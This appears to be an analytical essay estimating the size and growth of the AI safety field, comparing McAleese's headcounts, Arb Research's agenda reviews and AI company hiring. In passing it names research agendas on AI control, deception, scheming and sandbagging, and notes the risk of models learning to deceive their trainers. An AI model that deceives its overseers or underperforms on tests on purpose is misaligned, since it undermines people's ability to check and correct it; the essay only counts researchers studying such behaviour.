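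None of these choices brings the technical share back to 76%. Even among organisations that appear in both years, it fell from 72% to 57%. Nearly all of the non-technical growth in these organisations comes from five of them: the Centre for the Governance of AI (10 to 40), the Leverhulme Centre (4 to 25), Epoch AI (4 to 20), CSET (10 to 20) and the funder Open Philanthropy (5 to 15). Readers had disputed CSET's figure even when it was 10. The Leverhulme Centre's increase comes mostly from a looser counting rule, but the Centre for the Governance of AI may really have quadrupled.

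The technical share in 2022 is also uncertain. Hilton's three methods gave estimates from 56% to 85%, and the lowest is almost the same as McAleese's estimate for 2025. The field has probably shifted towards governance since 2022, given how many government offices and campaign groups have started since then, but the size of the shift is unclear.

People outside any listed organisation could shift the split between technical work and governance more than any of the rules in the table. They are mainly students, independent researchers and academics, and most of them do technical work. About 970 uncounted technical researchers would bring the technical share back to 76%. That is many more than the 604 in the table, but well within the "few thousand" people that 80,000 Hours believes work on major AI risks.

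Some people don't fit either category. Much of the Leverhulme Centre's relevant work is testing what AI systems can do, and its researchers use the results to advise policymakers. McAleese counts all 25 of the centre's staff as non-technical. The same tests would count as technical work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

### What people in the field corrected

Estimates for the same organisation can differ widely, and those for CHAI range from 10 to 41. The 41 comes from an earlier list by Gavin Leech. A critic replied that CHAI's entire staff was 24, even with visiting fellows and assistants, and Leech explained that he had included PhD students. McAleese put the number at 25 in 2022 and 10 in 2025. In the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a CHAI researcher called the 10 a major undercount and estimated 18 technical full-time equivalents. CHAI publishes a staff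 page, the kind of source McAleese considered most reliable, but the researcher warned that not everyone on it works on AI safety.

The same researcher also objected more broadly that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, not people working on AI safety. Many academics do technical safety research without calling it that. McAleese agreed, giving the example of someone who thinks of themselves as a language-model researcher and divides their time between ordinary testing and new alignment methods. The CHAI researcher replied that even some people who work on safety more or less full time don't use the label. Some staff at safety organisations do other work, which inflates the count, but the researcher expected the missing academics to outweigh them.

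Many Chinese groups were also missing from the technical list, according to the CHAI researcher, including some that openly describe their work as AI safety. The researcher pointed to a Beijing institute with "AI safety and superalignment" in its web address. The technical table has one group in China, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 people. The non-technical table has four Chinese organisations with 35 people in total. Since the count has more technical than non-technical people worldwide, China probably doesn't have more than three times as many people in AI safety policy as in technical research. More likely, policy organisations write more in English and are easier to find from abroad.

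Another reader listed three policy groups that McAleese had left out, Good Ancestors, Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations. McAleese had not come across them in the search and promised to work on including them. Someone else thought that dozens of organisations doing at least some safety work were missing. Any search for organisations by topic is likely to miss groups that few others link to or write about.

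The Leverhulme Centre's figure of 25 is the clearest overcount. If only a quarter of those people work on the governance of very powerful AI, the right figure is about 6, close to the 4 that McAleese gave in 2022. McAleese accepted that the estimate might be too high and offered to reduce it, but the revised tables still list 25 for the Leverhulme Centre and 10 for CHAI.

One reader tried to estimate the overall error from McAleese's own revisions. The 2025 dataset gives higher headcounts for past years than the 2022 dataset did. If each new count includes people whom earlier counts missed, the latest one must be missing people too, and the reader thought it should be 50% to 100% higher, which would mean 1,650 to 2,200 people instead of 1,100. McAleese replied that the lists were longer, but that the method for estimating past staff had also changed in a way that raises the early figures.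 Some of the upward revision therefore isn't evidence of missing people, so the lower end of the range seems easier to defend.

### Updates and rival figures in 2026

In a discussion of the November 2025 essay *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd, who had supplied some of McAleese's data, estimated that about 150 organisations promote AI safety. McAleese's printed tables list 106 active ones, after removing a duplicate entry for Apart Research and counting the five organisations that appear in both tables once. The other 44 are probably small or do something McAleese wouldn't include, such as careers advice. The typical technical organisation in the table has five people, and 44 more of that size would add 220, for a total of about 1,300. Missing organisations alone therefore don't explain the gap between 1,100 and "a few thousand". Most of the difference would have to come from larger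 teams at the listed organisations and from people who belong to none.

In late April 2026, a newcomer to the field reviewed the published evidence on hiring in AI safety and found no new headcount. They named the 80,000 Hours figure of 400 as the latest high-quality estimate, did not mention McAleese's 2025 count, and listed a reliable total for 2026 among the things somebody should publish. They found even less on governance, where there was hardly any public information about what organisations needed.

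The review does have figures for people entering the field. Research fellowships, short training programmes with a mentor, were likely to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. Another 15 to 20 programmes prepared people for governance and policy, and the reviewer's best guess was that several hundred people finished them each year. If the research fellowships last three months on average, their participants do the work of about 500 to 625 full-time people over the year. That is roughly half of McAleese's 2025 total, and the 2025 tables mostly leave these participants out.

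Counting these fellows raises the same question as counting PhD students in a research group. Hilton excluded people who were still training, while McAleese's 80 "others" in 2022 included some. Most of the graduates can't have taken jobs at the organisations McAleese listed, because 2,000 new staff in a year would nearly triple the field. MATS reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, but it is one of the most selective programmes, and the reviewer doubted that the fellowships as a whole did better.

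The review also estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide decide which AI safety projects receive grants. McAleese's tables include only one funder, Open Philanthropy, whose 15 people are in the non-technical table under "research". Counting all the grantmakers would add at most 45 people to the non-technical count. The missing students and academics are a much larger group and mostly technical, so a more complete count would probably find a technical share higher than 55%.

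## What the growth curves show

McAleese also fitted growth curves to both lists of organisations. The number of technical researchers rises by 28% a year in the 2022 curve and by 21% in the 2025 curve. McAleese did not use staff records for these curves, but inferred each organisation's size in earlier years from the year it started and its approximate size at the time of the count. Comparing the two counts directly gives growth of about 30% a year for technical research and 78% for non-technical work, but some of that growth comes only from the list getting longer.

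### Fitted rates and doubling times

A number that grows exponentially rises by the same percentage every year:

N(t) = N₀(1 + g)^t

where N₀ is the starting number, g is the annual growth rate and t is the number of years. At 28% a year, 200 people become 256 after one year and about 419 after three. The time needed to double depends only on the rate:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The doubling times below follow from McAleese's rates.

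| Curve | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Technical organisations, 2022 model | 14% | 5.3 years |
| Technical researchers, 2022 model | 28% | 2.8 years |
| Technical organisations, 2025 model | 24% | 3.2 years |
| Technical FTEs, 2025 model | 21% | 3.6 years |

In the 2022 model, staff grew twice as fast as organisations, and in the 2025 model, staff grew slightly more slowly than organisations. The results differ because McAleese changed the assumption about when organisations had hired their staff, not because organisations stopped hiring.

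### Two ways of filling in the past

The 2022 model assumed that each organisation's staff rose in a straight line from zero in its first year to its 2022 level. The 2025 model counts each organisation's current staff in every year since it started. McAleese confirmed this in the LessWrong comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, after a reader who remembered the field in 2015 questioned the figure for that year.

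Suppose the field consists of two organisations. One started in 2015 and has 20 people in 2025, and the other started in 2020 and has 30.

| Assumption | 2016 | 2020 | 2025 | Annual growth, 2016–2025 | Annual growth, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant staff | 20 | 50 | 50 | 11% | 0% |
| Staff rising from zero | 2 | 10 | 50 | 43% | 38% |

Both rows use the same facts about the same organisations. If each organisation's staff is assumed to be constant over time, the estimated size of the field grows only when a new organisation starts. When an existing organisation doubles its staff, its figures for all past years double too, so the hiring never appears as growth.

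The same exercise can be repeated for the real field using the printed table of technical organisations. If each organisation's staffing is constant, a straight line through the logarithms of the yearly totals from 2010 to 2025 gives growth of 21% a year, the same as McAleese's published rate. If staff rise from zero instead, as the older model assumed, the same list gives 31%. That is slightly faster than the older model's 28%, so the fall from 28% to 21% between the two models is not evidence that the field slowed down.

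Estimates that don't depend on back-filling give some idea of which assumption is better. The last two columns here come from the rebuilt series.

| Year | Other estimate | Constant staff | Staff rising from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | At most 30, as the reader recalled | 56 | 22 |
| 2017 | About 30 (Todd) | 110 | 35 |
| 2020 | About 50 (Vox) | 154 | 70 |
| 2021 | Fewer than 100 at seven organisations (Hogarth and Benaich) | 264 | 87 |
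| 2022 | 197 at listed organisations (McAleese) | 386 | 132 |

Up to 2021, the rising line is much closer to the older estimates. The constant series is too high in the early years largely because of DeepMind, which accounts for 30 of the 56 people in 2015. McAleese counted 30 safety researchers there from 2010, the year the company started, and agreed that this was probably too many. The older estimates may all have missed the same lesser-known researchers, but the constant series would be right only if they had missed more than two-thirds of the field in 2017.

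By 2022 the rising line is too low. It assigns no staff to organisations that started that year, although McAleese counted 40 people at six of them at the time. As McAleese pointed out, a straight line fits organisations that hire steadily but not those that grow quickly and then level off.

The reader who wanted to raise the 2025 total by 50% to 100% had noticed that the 2025 analysis showed more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2022 analysis showed fewer than 50. Nearly all of this revision comes from a changed assumption about how staffing grew. If staff are assumed to rise from zero, the 2022 list gives about 25 people in 2016 and the 2025 list gives about 26. Assuming constant staffing instead raises the 2025 list's figure to 108. The 2025 total may still be far too low, but this revision is poor evidence of that.

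Back-filling can also miss organisations that have disappeared. Encultured AI, which had two people in the 2022 count, isn't in the 2025 table, even as a closed organisation. Omissions like this make past headcounts look smaller and growth look faster. The number of missing organisations is unknown, since only three of the 70 technical organisations in the 2025 list had closed.

Dated employment records would give a more direct measure of growth. AI Watch has a start date for 88% of its positions. Subtracting recorded departures from recorded starts leaves about 560 active positions at the end of 2010 and 4,330 at the end of 2021, or growth of about 20% a year. That is close to McAleese's 21%, but probably by coincidence, because missing end dates inflate the counts for later years.

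### Growth between the two counts

The safest way to estimate growth since 2022 is to compare two counts that McAleese made almost exactly three years apart, each based on organisations as they were at the time.

| Comparison | 2022 | 2025 | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, as counted | 277 | 604 | 30% | 2.7 years |
| Technical, without the 2022 "other" row | 197 | 604 | 45% | 1.9 years |
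| Technical, also adding missed organisations to 2022 | 340 | 604 | 21% | 3.6 years |
| Non-technical, as counted | 86 | 489 | 78% | 1.2 years |
| Non-technical, without "other", adding missed organisations | 204 | 489 | 34% | 2.4 years |

With the original 2025 count of 620 technical staff, before McAleese corrected the duplicate entry, the first two rates are 31% and 47%.

The third and fifth rows add the organisations that the 2022 count missed, at their 2025 size. If those organisations have grown since 2022, the adjusted 2022 total is too large, so 21% and 34% are probably close to the lowest plausible growth rates. If they were half their 2025 size in 2022, the rates are about 31% and 52%.

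The adjusted technical rate happens to equal the published 21%, but the published rate is an average over 15 years. The series behind it has 386 people in 2022, so it grows by only 16% a year over the last three years. Assuming that staff rise from zero gives 66% a year for the same three years. The direct comparison is better than either because it uses a count made in 2022.

*AI safety undervalues founders*, by Ryan Kidd of MATS, gives a similar figure of 25% annual growth in "deployed research talent". Kidd doesn't explain how this was measured or whether it covers the whole field or just people who passed through MATS. Kidd also supplied some of McAleese's data, so the figure isn't clearly an independent check. At 25% a year, a field grows about sixfold in eight years. Kidd wanted it to grow between tenfold and a hundredfold in that time, which would require growth of 33% to 78% a year.

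### Governance and the straight line

For non-technical work, McAleese found that a straight line fitted the data from 2010 to 2025 well, although growth seemed to speed up around 2023. A straight line adds the same number of people every year, so percentage growth falls over time. The line through the rebuilt series adds about 33 people a year, or 7% of the 2025 total. It is below zero before 2012, so it can't describe the early years.

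The revised text of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* still describes the linear models as growth of about 30% a year. That is the compound rate from 10 people in 2010 to 489 in 2025. The 2010 figure is the number of DeepMind governance staff in the 2025 table, assigned to the year the company was founded. Starting instead in 2014, when the total calculated this way is 49, lowers the rate to 23%.

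The acceleration is easier to believe. Organisations founded in 2023 and 2024 have 184 non-technical staff, or 92 per founding year, compared with an average of 36 for each of the previous five years. The European AI Office and the British and American AI safety institutes account for 85 of the 184. Governments seldom create offices on this scale, so projecting the same pace into the later 2020s would be risky.

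Governance grew faster than technical safety in every version of the direct comparison. In the back-filled series, the two rates are almost equal for the last three years, at 18% and 16%, although one reader concluded from the curves that governance was growing even more slowly than technical safety, including in those years. Governance also grew faster by another measure McAleese reports, the number of researchers who use the label "AI governance" on Google Scholar, which rose from 45 to more than 300 in three years, or about 88% a year. But people choose these labels themselves, and some probably studied the same subjects before the label became popular.

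### The forecast for 2025

McAleese's 2022 model forecast 484 technical researchers for 2025. The 2025 count was 620, later corrected to 604, so the forecast was about 20% below the corrected count.

Most of the error seems to come from the starting point. At 28% growth a year, a projection of 484 implies about 231 people in 2022, well below the 277 McAleese counted that year. McAleese had fitted the curve to an earlier table of 237 people, including only 50 from the Alignment Forum, which was entered in the model as an organisation that started in 2018. Starting from 277, the same rate gives 581, 4% below the corrected count.

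The result is fairly good for a simple model, but it is a weak test of the growth rate. The 2025 count added the organisations missed in 2022 and dropped the independent researchers. These changes partly cancel out, which would have helped the forecast whether or not the 28% growth rate was right.

In spring 2024 McAleese applied the same rate to the whole field, after Vaipan asked on a forum whether the figure of 400 was out of date. At 28% a year, 400 people would have grown to about 580 in eighteen months. Steady growth from 400 to the 1,100 counted in 2025 would have put the field at about 660 by then. McAleese had fitted the rate only to technical researchers, so it didn't reflect the rapid growth in governance. McAleese also suspected that the true number was much higher because academic work had grown faster than new organisations.

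The 2022 analysis forecast 1,000 technical researchers by 2028 in one place and by 2030 in another. The count was 604 in September 2025. It would reach 1,000 in the first half of 2028 if it grew 21% a year, or in the second half of 2027 if it grew 30% a year.

### Did growth flatten in 2025?

The curves on the 2025 graphs rise less steeply at the end, and a reader asked whether growth was levelling off into an S-curve. McAleese replied that it was only September, so the graphs didn't include organisations that would start later in the year.

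The technical table has 15 organisations that started in 2024 and five that started in 2025. The 2025 count covers only about nine months, but that explains only part of the drop. At the same rate, a full year would have roughly seven, still less than half of the 2024 number.

New organisations also take time to be noticed. The list behind the 2022 curve had six technical organisations founded that year, while the 2025 list has 14, though McAleese may have dated or classified a few of them differently in the earlier list. If the 2025 list missed new organisations at the same rate, its five new organisations would become about 12, close to the number in each of the three preceding years. The curves also assume that each organisation's staff stays constant, so hiring by existing organisations can't raise the last point relative to the earlier ones. The graphs would therefore tend to flatten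 at the end even if the field's growth hadn't slowed.

### AI companies grew faster

Employment at the leading AI companies has grown several times as fast as the counts of safety researchers. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (Heninger, 2025) estimates that staff numbers multiplied by 2.0 a year at OpenAI, 2.4 at Anthropic and 1.4 at DeepMind. Some of the data came from market-research firms that don't publish their methods. Using figures Epoch AI collected from the media instead, Heninger got 1.7 for OpenAI and 3 for Anthropic.

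Later reporting supports the lower estimates of OpenAI's headcount. Heninger had put its staff at about 7,400 in 2025, but in March 2026 the Financial Times reported 4,500 employees and a plan to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported 770 employees in late 2023, so even on the lower figure, OpenAI's workforce roughly doubled each year until March 2026.

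Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, about 170% more than a year before. At that rate, the workforce doubles in a little over eight months. If the number of technical safety researchers grows by 30% a year while company staff double, the number of employees per safety researcher rises by more than half every year.

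These rates don't measure growth in AI research, because company staff include salespeople, lawyers and product designers. Epoch AI's *AI companies* also warns that its figures for different companies aren't quite comparable, since OpenAI's total includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may fall outside the AI division. A reader of McAleese's analysis estimated that the wider field of AI capabilities was growing by 30% to 40% a year, based partly on the number of machine-learning papers, which had doubled about every two years, or 41% a year. If the unadjusted 30% growth rate for technical safety research is right, it may have roughly kept pace with capabilities since 2022.

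Kidd's essay *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that AI safety is falling behind because it lacks people to found and run organisations, not because it lacks applicants. A later version reports that applications to MATS were growing by a factor of 1.8 a year from prospective fellows and 2.2 from mentors, while the number of people deployed in research was growing by a factor of 1.25. Kidd, who runs an AI safety organisation, acknowledged the conflict of interest. A critic replied that large employers such as Anthropic and DeepMind could absorb plenty of people, and doubted that the field's recent growth had done much for safety.

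Since about 2025, growth in staff has also become a worse guide to growth in work. Rai (2026) reported in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that AI wrote most of it. Code is an imperfect measure of research, but safety researchers use the same tools, and a headcount counts each researcher the same in 2026 as in 2022.

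## Counts made agenda by agenda

In counts by agenda, about nine-tenths of technical safety work is in interpretability, evaluations, and methods for shaping and monitoring the behaviour of current models. Theory has well under a hundred people. The counts don't support much finer detail, because each agenda's estimate took an hour or two, the ranges are wide, and the same researcher often appears under several agendas.

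### Larsen and Lifland's table, 2022

*(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, published by Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland in August 2022, lists 24 groups and approaches, with the problem each one focused on, its work at the time and its size. The document took about 75 hours, and Larsen wrote most of it. Larsen and Lifland warned that the researchers they described had not endorsed it, and that they themselves knew little about academic work.

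The sizes are in different units. Redwood Research has 12 to 15 research staff, David Krueger's university lab has seven students, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI has about 20 FTEs, with a question mark. One row is a single person's summer project, and two academic labs have no stated size. If the differences in units are ignored, the stated sizes add up to about 230 to 250 people. McAleese counted 197 people at listed organisations at about the same time. Much of the difference comes from Anthropic, where Larsen and Lifland counted 35 technical staff and McAleese counted 15 safety researchers.

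They also placed 12 of the groups on a scale from conceptual work (reasoning about how to align powerful AI) to applied work (experiments on existing systems). Combining that scale with the groups' sizes gives 16 people in mostly conceptual groups, 44 to 51 in mixed ones and 110 to 113 in mostly applied ones. By 2022, the theorists who had dominated the field's early years were already a small minority.

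The table doesn't show how many people worked on any one method. Interpretability appears in the rows for Anthropic, Conjecture and Redwood, which had 67 to 70 people in total, but all three groups also did other work. Together they could have had a dozen interpretability researchers or several dozen.

### How the shallow reviews work

The next attempt, Gavin Leech's *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), was organized by agenda and was the first of three annual lists. Leech, who had also made the earlier estimate that Hilton adapted, argued that nobody can improve how a field divides its effort without knowing how it is divided now. Each entry summarizes the agenda in one sentence, explains how it would help, and lists some of the people involved, its funders, critics, recent papers and an estimated number of FTEs.

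The first list included any agenda that Leech knew of and that at least one person had recently worked on. Leech expected the list to contain more than ten inaccurate claims and warned that its categories overlapped substantially. A dozen of its staff estimates are just question marks.

The reviewers spent about an hour on each entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) and about two hours on each in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), by Leech's research organisation, Arb Research. For the 2025 list, Arb's team collected more than 3,000 links, sorted them roughly with language models, and then went through them by hand. The team asked ten friends in the field to read the draft and 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

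Most of this effort went into finding papers. The method notes describe in detail how the reviewers searched for papers, but not how they estimated staff numbers, which is harder. An agenda has no payroll or staff page. Its researchers may be spread across five employers and spend only part of their time on it. The reviewers used only public information, so they gave ranges, many of which look more like size categories than separate estimates. Of the 63 agendas with a figure in 2025, 21 are listed as either "1–10" or "10–50".

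Such ranges can be loose. The 2024 review originally listed Alex Altair's small theory group at 1 to 10 FTEs. After Altair replied that the average over the year was 2, the figure was corrected. Few agendas had someone who could give such an exact number.

The 2025 entries also contained errors. Someone from AE Studio, a consultancy with its own safety agenda, pointed out that the titles of the three papers listed for it didn't exist, although the links led to real work. The entry also cited a critique with a placeholder link. The person from AE Studio suspected that a language model had written these citations. The errors got past all the checking, but they don't show that the entry's estimate of 15 FTEs is wrong.

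### The distribution in 2025

Arb Research sorted 74 agendas into seven sections. The totals below are the sums of the low and high ends of the ranges, with "100+" counted as 100.

| Section | What the work involves | Agendas | No estimate | FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box safety (interpretability) | Studying what happens inside a model | 14 | 0 | 384–934 |
| Black-box safety | Training, filtering and monitoring models, mostly without looking inside | 25 | 9 | 311–915 |
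| Evaluations | Testing what models can do and tend to do | 12 | 0 | 361–690 |
| Making AI solve it | Using AI systems to supervise or explain other AI systems | 5 | 1 | 20–80 |
| Theory | Mathematical and conceptual work | 9 | 1 | 14–73 |
| Safety by construction | Designing systems that are safe from the start | 3 | 0 | 12–115 |
| All sections, including 40–65 for multi-agent work | | 74 | 11 | 1,142–2,872 |

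The first three sections account for 92% of the total at the low end of the ranges and 88% at the high end. Uncertainty in the estimates can't explain the gap between them and theory, since even the lowest figure for interpretability is more than five times the highest for theory. That is a difference of at least 1.4 points on 80,000 Hours' neglectedness scale, more than the difference made by the rise from 400 to 1,100 people.

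The order of the first three sections is less certain, because their ranges overlap almost completely and nine black-box agendas have no estimate. Those nine include the ordinary fine-tuning of commercial models, character training (shaping a model's personality and values) and writing rules for models to follow. The big AI companies do a lot of this work, so black-box safety is probably the largest section by a wide margin.

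A blank never means that nobody works on the agenda. Agent foundations, the attempt to define mathematically what an agent with goals is, has no figure but has ten listed outputs and at least eight named researchers. Debate has no figure either, although people at DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute work on it.

Capability evaluations, attacks on current models, and safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests are each listed as "100+", with no upper limit. If each actually had 300 people, the high total would be about 3,500 instead of 2,872.

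Adding up the low ends and the high ends of 63 ranges exaggerates the uncertainty, as it did with McAleese's 2022 table. Adding the geometric means of each range's two ends gives a total of about 1,700. If the errors were independent and the "100+" entries were exactly 100, the total would lie between roughly 1,600 and 1,900. This narrow range is for the number of filled places on the list, which may exceed the number of people because one person can fill several.

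### The same people under several agendas

Arb Research states that people and work can appear under more than one agenda. This is sensible in a guide for finding the right person to talk to, but it means that adding up the staff estimates can count the same person more than once. Stephen Casper, who studies how to keep dangerous knowledge out of AI models, is named under five agendas that each have their own estimate: unlearning, data filtering, safeguards for downloadable models, weapons evaluations and miscellaneous evaluations.

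The estimates for two of the interpretability agendas may cover largely the same people. "Pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" are each estimated at 30 to 60 people, and their lists of names begin with the same seven people in the same order. The seven include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, neither of whom works full time on interpretability. If the two estimates describe one group, the section's total is 30 to 60 too high.

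The 2023 list similarly includes two entries for activation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering the signals inside it. One entry treats it as a way of understanding models, with about 15 FTEs, and the other as a way of controlling them, with about 20. The entries cite the same papers and share two of their leading researchers. The total could be about 35 FTEs, or only about 20 if both entries count the same people.

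In principle, FTEs avoid this problem because each agenda gets only its share of a researcher's time. But that requires knowing how researchers divide their time, which author lists don't show. The reviewers seem instead to have roughly estimated how many people were active in each area.

The effect on the total depends on how many agendas the average person is counted under:

N = S / k

where N is the number of people, S is the sum of the estimates and k is the average number of entries per person. With S at 1,700, the field has about 1,130 people if k is 1.5, and 850 if k is 2. To match the 604 technical researchers in McAleese's corrected table, k would have to be 2.8.

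An average of 2.8 seems high for a whole field, although not for its best-known members. More likely, Arb Research also counted people whom McAleese missed. It searched for papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, so it found academics who belong to no safety organisation. The two effects can't be separated without a list of names, so the sum of 1,100 to 2,900 is poor evidence that the field is larger than McAleese thought.

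### McAleese's categories

McAleese avoided double counting by giving each organisation one label. The middle column below adds up the 2025 table as first printed. The last column leaves out the three closed organisations and corrects the duplicate entry for Apart Research.

| Category | As printed | Active, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous | 220 | 190 |
| Interpretability | 122 | 122 |
| Evaluations | 100 | 100 |
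| LLM safety (safety of language models) | 87 | 82 |
| Reinforcement learning safety | 29 | 29 |
| AI security | 21 | 21 |
| Agent foundations | 18 | 8 |
| AI control | 11 | 11 |
| Nine smaller categories | 41 | 41 |
| Total | 649 | 604 |

The three largest categories by number of organisations are miscellaneous, LLM safety and interpretability. LLM safety has 15 organisations, while evaluations has three. McAleese wrote that the same three categories are also the largest by FTEs, but evaluations rank third on that measure and LLM safety fourth, because the three evaluators are large. The AI Security Institute has 50 people, METR 31 and Apollo Research 19, whereas the typical LLM safety group is a university lab or small nonprofit with three to five.

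A single label works well for a company like Goodfire, which only does interpretability, but badly for large employers. McAleese files all 40 of Anthropic's researchers under interpretability. Arb Research lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic, and only one is called interpretability. The others work on areas such as control, evaluations, the model's character and preventing misuse. If half of the 40 belonged to the other teams, interpretability would have 102 people, about the same as evaluations.

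Giving each organization a single label can also undercount an agenda. DeepMind has a well-known interpretability team, but McAleese's table puts all 30 of its researchers under "miscellaneous". The table lists 11 people, ten of them at Redwood, under AI control, which aims to get useful work from a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Arb Research says the AI Security Institute, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic work on control too, and estimates 5 to 50 FTEs. McAleese's figure therefore doesn't show that control is neglected, because the other four organizations work on more than one agenda and are counted under other labels.

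The two methods have opposite faults, so findings that appear in both are more believable. In both, interpretability and evaluations are many times larger than theory. Interpretability accounts for 20% of the active researchers in McAleese's table and about a third of the 2025 agenda total. The true share could easily be between the two, since close to a third of McAleese's researchers are listed under "miscellaneous" and some of them certainly work on interpretability.

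### The weight of routine post-training

Post-training has the largest headcount in any of the reviews. It is the stage at which a company turns a raw text-predicting model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests, for example by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Leech gave it about 1,000 FTEs in 2023 but called it "not really an agenda", and the 2024 review gave it "1000+" and called it a "non-agenda".

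| FTEs | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine post-training | about 1,000 | 1,000+ | more than 500 |
| All other stated estimates | about 500 | 550–1,350 | 1,142–2,872 |

In 2024, the post-training entry alone is between 43% and 65% of the total, depending on which ends of the other ranges are used. Including it lowers every other share. For example, the year's interpretability entries add up to 129 to 286 FTEs, which is 21% to 24% of the total without post-training and 8% to 12% with it.

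The case for including this work is that post-training is the main reason current models behave as well as they do, and some researchers think that steadily improving such methods may be enough. The 2024 review lists the conditions for that, including that progress is smooth and that models don't learn to deceive their trainers before anyone notices. But companies would pay for most of this work anyway, because customers want a model that follows instructions, so in 80,000 Hours' terms it is indirect effort.

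In 2025, Arb Research put the number at more than 500 "in some sense" in its text but left it out of the staff fields. The change from 1,000 to 500 is not evidence of a decline, since the companies were growing fast and neither figure seems to come from an actual count. The only safe conclusion from the two figures is that a claim about what share of safety researchers work on a particular problem means little unless we know whether the total includes post-training.

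The rest of the estimates also more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, at both the low and high ends of the range. *Methodology*, the 2025 review's page on how the team worked, puts the field's growth at around 20% a year, which would explain only a small part of the increase. The number of links rose from about 300 to about 800, and the reviewers say they both searched harder and found a larger field. They also split broad entries into narrower ones, each with its own range, so the same person could be counted in more places.

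### Which agendas grew, shrank or changed their names

The taxonomy changed every year. In 2023 and 2024 the main division was between understanding models and controlling them. In 2025 it was between black-box and white-box work, and the reviewers grouped agendas more by the type of solution and less by the prominent person behind them. They describe the 2025 taxonomy as specific to that year. Whole sections therefore can't be compared across years, but some individual agendas can be followed.

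| Agenda | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | 1, for a summer | ? | 1 | 10–100 |
| Capability evaluations | no separate entry | about 63 | 100+ | 100+ |
| AI control | no entry | 10? | 9 | 5–50 |
| Sparse coding | no entry | no separate entry | 10–50 | 50–100 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | no entry | no separate entry | 10–50 | 2–20 |
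| Conjecture's agenda | about 20 | 11? | 1–10 | no public output |
| Shard theory | 4–6 | 4 | 1–10 | no entry |
| Natural abstractions | about 2 | 2? | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | no entry | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The clearest growth is in monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In 2022 this was one person's summer project, and the 2024 estimate was still one FTE, for a plan to keep such reasoning honest. During 2024, companies began releasing models that reason at length in writing, which gave safety researchers new material to study. By 2025 the agenda had 17 listed outputs, people at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were working on it, and the low end of the estimate had risen to 10 FTEs. Emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model to do one narrow bad thing can make it behave badly in general, was a new agenda in 2025, with an estimated 10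 to 50 FTEs.

Evaluations also grew, and the best evidence is the headcounts of named organisations. Leech put 13 people at ARC Evals and 14 at Apollo Research in 2023. Two years later, McAleese counted 31 at METR, the new name of ARC Evals, and 19 at Apollo. The new AI Security Institute had 50. But the increase from one main evaluations entry in 2024 to 12 agendas in 2025 is mostly due to classification. The 12 include separate entries for deception, scheming and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), which the same researchers often study together.

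The estimate for control changed from 9 to a range of 5–50 because the entry changed from one organisation to a method. The 2023 and 2024 figures count only Redwood. Control did spread to four large employers, but the lower end of 5 can't be right because Redwood alone has more staff than that.

Sparse coding breaks a model's internal signals into features that people can understand. The low end of its headcount estimate rose from 10 to 50 in the same year that DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results with the method and gave it lower priority. The increase is still plausible, because the reviewers found 44 outputs on sparse coding that year, more than on any other agenda except attacks on current models, and academics often continue with a method after a leading team has moved on. But the 2025 headcount may be a poor guide to how many people still work on it at the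 end of 2026.

Weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, seems to have shrunk from 10–50 people to 2–20. OpenAI's Superalignment team had championed it. In 2024 the reviewers listed the team's name as defunct, and a reader pointed out that the team itself had dissolved, not just the name. The reviewers replied that related work was continuing elsewhere in the company. Some of the decline is probably real, but the 2025 list also puts two papers on weak-to-strong generalisation under a new black-box agenda that has no staff estimate, so the total leaves out anyone who moved with them.

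Conjecture's decline is more convincing because all the estimates cover the same company. Larsen and Lifland gave it about 20 people in 2022, and the reviews later gave figures of 11 and 1–10. In 2025 Arb Research found no public output on AI safety from the company, although McAleese still listed ten people there.

Shard theory disappeared as a heading, but most of its people stayed in the field. It was an attempt to explain how training gives a system its values, using human values as the model. The 2024 review already called the entry "descendents of" shard theory and described it as more experimental than before. In 2025 its best-known researcher, Alex Turner, was at DeepMind and appeared under newer agendas, such as one on how stories about AI affect the models trained on them. Comparing only the headings would wrongly suggest that four to six people had left the field.

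Some apparent growth comes only from the switch to ranges. The estimate for natural abstractions, the study of whether different minds arrive at the same concepts, went from "2?" to "1–10" with much the same researchers. The estimate for mild optimisation, the attempt to build systems that settle for good enough, went from "2?" in 2023 to "?" in 2024 and 10–50 in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to believe, given only four outputs that year.

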